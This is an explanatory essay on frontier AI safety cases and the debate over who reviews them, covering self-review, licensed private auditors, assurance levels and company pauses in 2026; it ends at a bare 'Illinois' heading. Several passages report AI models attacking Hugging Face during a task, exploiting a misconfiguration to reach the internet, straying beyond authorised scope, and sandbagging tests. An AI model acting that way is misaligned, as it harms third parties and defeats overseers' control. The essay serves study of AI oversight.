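# Who reviews frontier AI safety cases, when regulators step in, and what follows from a deficient case

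## What a safety case is and what reviewing one involves

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Operators of nuclear plants, chemical works and oil platforms have written them for decades, usually for a regulator with the power to stop the work if the argument does not hold up. The idea has since spread to AI, especially to frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. The concern is that a model could cause harm on a very large scale by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by escaping its developers' control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought safety cases into their policies on severe risk, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body,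 made them a research agenda in 2024. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

Most of the disagreement about safety cases concerns who reviews them once they are written, when in a model's life the review happens, and what follows if a case is deficient. To judge the proposals on these questions, it helps to know fairly exactly what a safety case contains.

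### The four parts, and a worked sketch

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that much of the later work uses, and divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies which system the argument covers, who may use it and how, and under what assumptions. The objectives define "safe enough", ideally as a number. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer works. The arguments link the evidence to the objectives by showing why it gives sufficient reason to think that the developer has met them. Good test results alone are not a safety case, and neither is a list of best practices that the developer followed, because the reader still has to work out why they make the system safe enough.

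The sketch concerns a hypothetical model of a familiar kind. It has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It was trained on web text using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, then on human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free account can use it through a programming interface, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. These details define the scope of the safety case. The objective is to meet a stated risk limit, which requires the probability that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more to stay below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) a year.

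The argument, known as an inability argument, is that the model lacks the skills to do such harm even if it tried. It relies on red lines, which are levels of dangerous capability that the model must not cross. The reader has to accept that a model would have to cross at least one red line to cause a catastrophe on that scale, and that this model falls short of them all. A report identifying the risks and a consultation with named experts support the placement of the red lines. The evidence that the model falls short of them comes from capability evaluations, which the developer hands over with the script that ran them; a report by outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model do damage); and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release.

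The case also leaves a margin for one year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and for further training with over a tenth of the original pre-training compute. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sufficient, even for near-term systems. A reviewer would question the inference from "the model failed these tests" to "the chance of catastrophe is below the limit". The case depends almost entirely on that inference, which is largely expert judgement, because none of the evidence measures a yearly probability. Establishing a rate below one in ten million from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about thirty million years of operation without a disaster. An early safety case might do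 better with a less ambitious objective, such as staying under a capability threshold, which Buhl and colleagues also allow. The developer would then have to justify the threshold.

Inability arguments stop working as models improve. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the company's critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A developer can't argue that a model at that level is too weak to be dangerous in that field, so it has to argue that its safeguards would work, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified that the model will cause no serious harm. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, there were no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments.

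### The burden of proof

A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. Suppose a developer tests a model for skill at designing pathogens and the model does badly, but the testers spent two days on it and used a crude setup. If the developer may proceed until someone shows the model to be dangerous, the low score is enough for it to go ahead. Under a safety case, the same score is weak evidence of safety, because the developer has not shown that a more determined user would fail too. A reviewer only has to point out this gap, which is much more manageable for an outsider with a few weeks of access than proving that the model can design a pathogen.

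Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think the AI literature has partly lost this idea. In their view, AI safety cases are written after development and amount to saying that nobody found anything wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. The criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a document that the developer starts during development and keeps updating after release. But their worked sketch is mostly about the finished model, so the criticism does apply to the sketch.

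The presumption of danger still allows some risk. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator may stop adding precautions once the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Somebody has to accept the risk that remains, and safety engineers call that person the risk owner.

### Producing, reviewing and deciding

Usually, the developer produces the safety case before a major decision, such as starting a training run or releasing a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then checks it for gaps and errors. Finally, a decision-maker uses the case to decide whether training, internal use or release goes ahead.

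Sometimes the same body reviews the case and makes the decision, as when a regulator grants or refuses a licence. For use inside a company, Buhl and colleagues suggest that one team write the case, another review it, and senior management decide. OpenAI's current arrangement is somewhat similar. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and another before public release. OpenAI says it may take its determinations to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight.

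It makes sense to keep the reviewer and the decision-maker separate because they answer different questions. The reviewer judges whether the argument holds, which takes the technical skill to rerun an evaluation and notice that it was too easy. The decision-maker judges whether to accept the remaining risk, and should be someone who can answer for the outcome. A reviewer who is also responsible for the launch date has a motive to find the argument sound, while a board of directors has the authority to delay a launch but probably cannot tell a strong biology evaluation from a weak one. However, Buhl and colleagues point out that more independent candidates for reviewer, such as an ethics board, tend to have less time and less hands-on experience with the models than an internal safety team.

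A reviewer works through the safety case part by part. In the sketch above, the reviewer would ask whether one year of improvement is a reasonable margin and whether the monitoring assistant catches what the developer assumes it does. If the developer chose the risk limit itself, the reviewer should examine that choice. The reviewer then checks whether the smaller claims together imply the objective, or whether a catastrophe could happen by a route that no red line covers. Finally, the reviewer judges how well each piece of evidence supports its claim and checks some of it directly, for instance by reproducing a few evaluations.

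Reviewing a safety case involves more than reading it. Wilkinson (2002), who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government when he wrote *Safety Cases*, reports that inspectors have found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made conditions look rather better than they were. The same can presumably happen with AI models, and a reviewer who sees only the document can't tell whether it has.

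Outsiders can also take part in smaller ways, by supplying one piece of evidence or advising the reviewer on a question in their field. A firm that spent a week red-teaming a model has helped with the safety case but has not reviewed it, and announcements that mention "external testing" can easily obscure the difference.

### Evaluations, audits and compliance reviews

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. It is only one piece of evidence, and a low score on a well-run evaluation can be reassuring yet have little bearing on the claim it is meant to support. An audit of a company's practices examines who signs off on what, how the company guards its systems, and whether its records match its conduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors tend to follow a more formal procedure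 than reviewers and offer a higher level of assurance, and that the term "compliance audit" usually refers to legal duties.

Homewood and colleagues write about compliance reviews, in which an independent outsider assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, and twelve companies had published one by May 2025. It applies to all of the developer's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns a single system. The framework can supply much of the safety case's argument ("this model is below our threshold, and our policy treats models below the threshold as safe"), but the safety case must also show that the policy is right to treat those models as safe. They distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and the company's implementation of it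 are good enough for the risks. An adequacy review is closer to a safety case review, though it still concerns the policy more than any one model.

A company can pass a compliance review even though its safety argument fails. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. If a different company adopted only this rule, it could train a model, rate it High for cyberattack, and test it in-house for three months behind weak containment, planning to add sufficient safeguards before release. A compliance reviewer would correctly pass the company, because the rule doesn't require safeguards for a High model during in-house testing. But a safety case for those three months would have to show that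 the model cannot do serious damage from inside the company, and with weak containment that argument fails.

The example is fairly realistic. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said the next month that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability, and that it wanted to revise its framework. A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models that the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The incident shows that harm can begin well before release, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was following either document in July.

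### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases exist because a company can follow the rules and still be unsafe. British safety law once relied heavily on detailed instructions. Wilkinson quotes a 1965 regulation that barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Such rules can work very well. The power press rules got much of the credit for a steep fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts they would have done as much without inspectors to enforce them. But a company can comply with every rule and never ask what the rules leave out.

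A run of disasters exposed that weakness. Nuclear plants already needed a licence, and with it a safety case, under a 1965 act. In 1974 several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough after a botched modification, and the explosion killed 28 people on the site. The 1976 Seveso disaster in Italy led to a European directive, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to assess their own sites and write safety reports. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation to the regulator (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

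Under the newer approach, the regulator sets the goal and the operator must show that it has met it. According to Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Cullen thought the document should first assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. Sujan and colleagues also report the complaint that the practice became box-ticking in places and so contributed to accidents.

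Applying the method to AI raises a further difficulty. The older regimes give the work to the operator because the operator knows the installation best. A frontier developer also knows its model better than any regulator does, but it doesn't understand the model the way an oil company understands a platform, because nobody yet understands in mechanical detail how these models work. OpenAI's guidelines on training, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, accordingly call safety cases an "aspirational north star".

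### Three questions and four positions

By late 2026, even some developers accept that the burden of proof should lie with them. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a post by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026). Later in the year, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

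People argue mostly about those omissions: who should review a safety case, when in a model's life they should review it, and what should follow if the case is deficient. The timing matters because training, internal use and release each carry their own risks. A case may be deficient because it is missing, incomplete, badly reasoned, based on false evidence or no longer true of the system.

Four positions answer these questions differently:

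- Developers should run the review themselves, with outside assessors of their own choosing, because they have the expertise and the access.
- Government should license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check developers against public safety goals, possibly with some legal protection for developers that pass.
- A public regulator should have the power to refuse, so that a developer may not start or continue an activity until the regulator has accepted its case.
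- Developers should be free to go ahead without prior approval, under laws that make them disclose what they know about the risks, and courts should deal with those whose safety cases prove negligent.

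## The case for review inside the company, with assessors it chooses

Frontier developers mostly review their own safety arguments today, and bring in outsiders when they find it useful. The first argument for keeping this arrangement is that developers know their models better than outsiders do. The staff who trained a model have seen its data, its behaviour at earlier stages and the tests it failed, while an outsider gets some documents and perhaps a few weeks of access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety process but do not replace it. It adds that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. If so, and a law required outsiders to approve every model, there would soon be too few competent outsiders to do the work.

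Methods also change quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models, and it now also monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company. If a regulator had written a rule in 2025 requiring developers to test dangerous models in a sandbox, a developer could have complied without adding that monitoring. The National Law Review, a legal news publication, suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

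*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the fullest argument for letting developers learn as they go. An engineer who estimates the risk from a nuclear plant can concentrate on accidents that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Someone assessing whether AI could help to make biological weapons has a much vaguer job. They must work out which steps a model can help with, for which weapons and for what sort of person, and whether that person could steal the model and retrain it. Nobody can answer these questions from experience, because the concern is mostly about models that do not exist yet. Mature answers could take decades, as they did in other industries.

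Karnofsky finds both halting AI development for that long and letting it continue unrestricted in the meantime unappealing. He would have companies publish rough commitments early, try them out, and revise them as problems appear, much as they do with products. Critics should then complain less about missing rigour and look at how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. Governments could encourage this process without fixing its results in detailed rules.

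The argument works better for a company's general policy than for the safety case of one dangerous model. A company can correct a clumsy policy the next year, but if it wrongly argues that a model can't break out of its test environment, it may correct the error only after the model has broken out. Karnofsky also wrote before the incidents of 2026, which gave developers real failures to learn from, at least in cybersecurity. Those failures should make revision more productive, but some of the harm fell on companies like Hugging Face.

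### The White House Accord

This position gained something like an official text on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed itself to four layers of control, which the National Law Review sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
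- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports from inside and outside, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a shift away from that approach, towards what Trump described as self-policing.

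The four layers do not include a safety case, and under the third, an external assessor checks only whether a system operates as intended. Suppose a company sets its monitoring system to flag any attempt by a model to reach the open internet. The system does this reliably, and the assessor reports that it operates as intended. If a model breaks into another server on the company's own network, which the system was never built to notice, the assessor's report is still accurate. A reviewer of a safety case would have asked whether the monitoring was enough to prevent serious harm, and would have had grounds to conclude that it was not.

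The Accord also does not specify the assessor's qualifications, what counts as independence, how to test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped to design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before starting, use defined criteria and submit to independent checks of their work. Her company sells AI assurance and would presumably benefit from such rules, but the gaps she describes are plain from the Accord's text.

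One supporter, the libertarian Cato Institute, counts part of this vagueness as an advantage because developers may choose their auditor without the government licensing anyone. The auditor can still find flaws in a company's process before they cause harm. If something does go wrong, the record should help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident or a gap in the best practice of the day. But nobody has said who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects it from legal action, and Cato fears that this gives the executive branch wide room to punish companies with little justification.

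### How a model passes through OpenAI

OpenAI has described its internal review in enough detail to follow a hypothetical model through it. Suppose the company wants to further train and then release a model that might be able to automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts as High capability.

OpenAI published guidelines for training in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Once the safety case is ready, another member of the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate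 of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in their performance review.

The dissent report is a good idea because it gives somebody the job of finding gaps in the safety case. But the dissenter still works for the company and probably has to keep working with the same colleagues. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, and they cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out.

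OpenAI uses an older process to decide whether to release a model. Safety staff run automated evaluations that serve as proxies for the dangerous capability, and may add expert red-teaming or more intensive tests by outsiders. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, which recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. For models under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The advisory group may get independent expert opinions at this point, but the framework doesn't require it to.

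The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Together with the full board, it oversees launches and can delay one until the company has dealt with the safety concerns.

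A single senior reviewer can stop a training run, but only the company's leadership or board can stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, and an outside assessor cannot stop either. It is a little odd that the veto is easiest to use during training, since the pressure to proceed would be stronger at release, when the company stands to make money. A reviewer who blocks training also blocks the eventual product, but a model that looked acceptable in training may look worse after the release tests.

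Some safeguards act faster in emergencies. Under the guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. According to the Chinese technology site IThome, OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These safeguards limit the damage when a safety case turns out to be wrong, but they don't help anyone judge the case beforehand.

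Anthropic's published policy has been similarly cautious about committing to outside help. Its 2025 version said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Homewood and colleagues would prefer the policy to name the conditions that trigger a consultation, since it is hard to find a company in breach of a policy that says only that it "may" consult experts. However, Anthropic had by then promised to commission outside reviews of whether it was following its policy.

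### What the chosen outsiders do

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outsiders' work in this system into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Suppose a developer finds that its model falls just short of a threshold for automating AI research. An assessor doing confirmation checks the developer's own work, perhaps by rerunning the tests near the threshold, where a scoring error could change the answer. For robustness, an assessor such as METR, a non-profit that studies what models can do autonomously, uses different tasks to see whether the conclusion holds. For supplementation, a specialist provides expertise the developer lacks, for example by designing a test, but doesn't judge the developer's claims.

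The Forum classes the review of a safety case as holistic review, which is a kind of confirmation. The reviewer looks for unstated assumptions, circular arguments and cases where the developer has taken a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum admits that documents show how the company meant its safeguards to work but may not show how they perform under stress, a weakness that Wilkinson's inspectors also met offshore. Combining holistic review with robustness testing would help, but the developer decides which kinds of assessment to buy, when, and in what depth.

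Homewood and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), are more specific about what a developer could ask for in a compliance review. They sketch three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts in the relevant fields |
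| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result in public, a summary to key stakeholders | A summary in public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
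| If the company falls short | No delay | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The top row lists pairings because few reviewers can do everything. The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to check procedures and handle secrets, but they know little about frontier models. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but are weaker on procedures and secrecy, and they had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Hiring both kinds of firm would cover these gaps, but each firm could then blame the other for what they missed.

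A reviewer may want the developer's business again. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors have reason to be lenient with large clients, especially small auditors that may get much of their revenue from one client. Auditors also benefit from a good reputation, which gives them some reason to be strict. Homewood and colleagues advise companies to pick a reviewer that sells them nothing else, including model evaluations. The advice is sound, but it would exclude any evaluation firm that the developer already pays, and such a firm may know the models better than anyone else outside the company.

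Homewood and colleagues also take the developers' worries about access seriously. An insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by logging what reviewers read and keeping sensitive papers in a monitored room. Getting employees to speak freely is harder. They may fear their managers or the effect on their pay, and a review showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could later help prove negligence.

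Even the comprehensive version delays only certain actions, and the company can still choose the minimalist one. The Accord calls for somewhat more than the left-hand column, because organisation charts can't show whether a monitoring system works. It doesn't call for publication, or for any delay while the company fixes problems.

### What the companies did in 2026

The best evidence for internal review is that it has stopped valuable work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next, and kept its largest planned frontier training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to research. Staff must now pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. New monitoring adds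 an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

In September, a research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. IThome reported that the halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but gave frontier models no internet access during training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

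Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. They show that OpenAI will make large sacrifices to repair its safeguards, but a safety case is supposed to expose a weakness before it causes an incident. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, which suggests that its earlier checks had missed a good deal. In the week that OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Supporters can fairly claim this as a success for outsiders whom the developer lets in, but it also means that the company's own search had missed those vulnerabilities.

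OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company found the problem before release and gave up a launch because of it, which is how the system should work. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny, so it is hard to say whether it would have responded to the same test results in the same way under less scrutiny.

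The main counterevidence is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

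Under Anthropic's old pledge, an internal reviewer's finding that a new model's safeguards were inadequate was a reason to stop, but under the new one it also matters how far ahead of its competitors the company is, which has no bearing on whether the model is safe. There is a respectable argument for the change. If a careful company stops while a careless rival carries on, the world may be no safer, and the careless company may end up with the best model.

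Karnofsky's approach has trouble with a case like this. He wants companies to revise their policies often, but the number of revisions doesn't show whether a company is learning or giving way to competition. His other test, whether the company resolves its open questions, is more useful. One of the hardest of those questions was whether to pause alone, and Anthropic answered it in a way that let it keep going.

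### The company can change the standard

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that if a model reaches Critical capability, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused a significant number of Astra workloads but allowed some training and evaluation to continue where the environment met its new security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time.

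OpenAI may have acted in good faith. Much of the framework dated from 2023, when its thresholds were partly guesswork, and OpenAI said the new safeguards were tougher than the old ones. But the company had written the rule, judged whether it covered Astra, decided which work could continue and begun drafting the replacement, so an outsider could not easily tell whether it had followed the rule or changed the rule to fit its actions.

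Defenders of internal review reply that a public commitment can be enforced. The Cato Institute argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could penalise companies that break their announced commitments. That threat should help deter a company from claiming that its controls were independently assessed when it never hired an assessor.

The objection has much less force against a company that changes its promise openly and then keeps the new one, as Anthropic could do with its revised policy. OpenAI says it will publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. Readers can then see that the standard has changed, but perhaps only after a model has passed under the new version. A company could meet much of this objection by fixing the standard before a training run begins and holding that model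 to it even if the policy later changes, but the Accord has no such provision.

The reply also doesn't apply to a company that has promised nothing. Cato itself points out that a new frontier lab could decline to follow the Accord. Courts might come to treat the four layers as industry custom and hold the lab to them anyway, but somebody would first have to bring a case, and the lab could keep training models until the court ruled.

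## The case for licensed private reviewers

When a developer arranges its own review, it sets the standard, picks the assessor and decides how much the assessor may see. Supporters of licensed private review want the government to set the standard and government-licensed private firms to do the checking.

They divide the work this way because each side does different things well. A legislature can decide how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear, but it would struggle to write a test for whether a model can help with one. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a related argument in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He doubts that officials could design safety standards that improve on what developers do now, and thinks an attempt might well make things worse. But he also doesn't want the public to take developers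 at their word. Investors believe Walmart's accounts because a private auditor has checked them, under rules that a public regulator oversees. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, no such auditor checked its safety policy, and people were left to argue about it online.

### How the market would work

The idea owes most to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and to Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be reviewed. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls the reviewers private regulators.

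Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping amateurs make pathogens. It sets that goal, perhaps with a limit on how much better an amateur may do with a model than with a search engine, and lets developers decide how to meet it. Companies and non-profits apply to be reviewers, and the government licenses several of them. Each developer then hires one.

The reviewer turns the goal into working rules. One reviewer might require a particular set of red-team tests before release, while another might use AI systems to monitor the developer's traffic for misuse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 proposal that builds on Hadfield and Clark's, quotes them as letting private regulators write requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations, as public regulators conventionally do. The government oversees the reviewers. If models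 that a reviewer passed keep helping amateurs beyond the limit, that reviewer loses its licence and its clients have to find another reviewer.

Reviewers might compete for clients by being lenient. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier paper on the same model, argues that the government would prevent this by holding all reviewers to the public goals, so they would compete only on other things, presumably price and convenience.

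Licensing private reviewers is a good approach where the government can measure the goal. If it licensed firms to review self-driving cars, it could count injuries per million miles and drop the firm whose clients had the highest rate. But an accident with a one-in-ten-million chance of happening each year is too rare for accident records to distinguish strict reviewers from lax ones. The government would have to use substitute measures, such as how often its own testers can break safeguards that a reviewer has passed, and would then need some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

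### Fathom's voluntary version

Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, promotes a similar plan under the name "independent verification organisations". The policy analyst Keller Scholl compares the two plans and argues against both in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the fullest critique of the idea.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government require developers to buy a reviewer's services, so a developer that passes gains little more than the right to keep operating. Under Fathom's plan, joining is voluntary, and developers that join get partial protection from certain kinds of legal liability.

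The two proposals also give reviewers different sanctions. Suppose a reviewer finds that a developer's misuse monitoring works in English but misses most attacks written in Portuguese. A reviewer with Hadfield and Clark's powers could fine the developer and keep it as a client while it fixes the problem. Scholl points out that Fathom's reviewer has no penalty that wouldn't cut off its own income. It can refuse to certify the developer and probably lose the client, or it can let the fault go. Most of the faults reviewers find will probably be moderate ones like this, which Hadfield and Clark's version handles better.

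A voluntary scheme is presumably easier to get through a legislature, but a developer with a poor safety case can stay out of it unless the legal protection is too valuable to give up.

### What a reviewer could see and conclude

A licence doesn't tell anyone how closely the reviewer looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. At each higher level the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust:

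| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Tests through a programming interface, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the documents; undisclosed systems |
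| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to model internals, unredacted safety cases, samples of logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that relies on compromised monitoring or on collusion |
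| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 was achievable by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

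Suppose a safety case claims that a new model's safeguards prevent serious cyberattacks. An AAL-1 auditor could attack the model for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel attacks. That report would be useful evidence for the safety case, but the auditor would have accepted most of the company's other statements without verifying them.

An AAL-2 auditor would read the safety case itself, rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, test what the model can do without its safeguards, and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The auditor would also confirm that the model on sale is the one the company tested. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to verify most or all aspects of a safety case, so AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an outsider could judge one. An AAL-2 audit is probably enough for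 a decision to release a model if nobody suspects the developer of hiding anything.

It is much less adequate for models inside the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where auditors correctly find that a flagship product is under control but miss a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal research model with broader permissions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, so an audit that sampled only released products would not have covered them. AAL-3 covers all of the company's activities unless there is a reason to exclude one, and auditors directly verify every material aspect of the safety case. A regulator that wants outside review of internal deployment should want AAL-3, though it may not exist yet.

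Even a deep audit may be little more than a compliance review. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release gate, but has not judged whether the gate is strict enough. Their scheme allows for that judgement, since they want auditors to define their own criteria where necessary and to compare the company with the best practice in the industry, but whoever commissions the audit would have to ask for it.

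Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Ball roughly calculates that public companies pay their financial auditors under 0.1% of revenue on average. At 0.1%, a developer with $500 million in revenue would have $500,000 for safety audits, enough for AAL-1, and one with $5 billion would have $5 million, which might pay for AAL-3.

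### Illinois: a duty to hire an auditor

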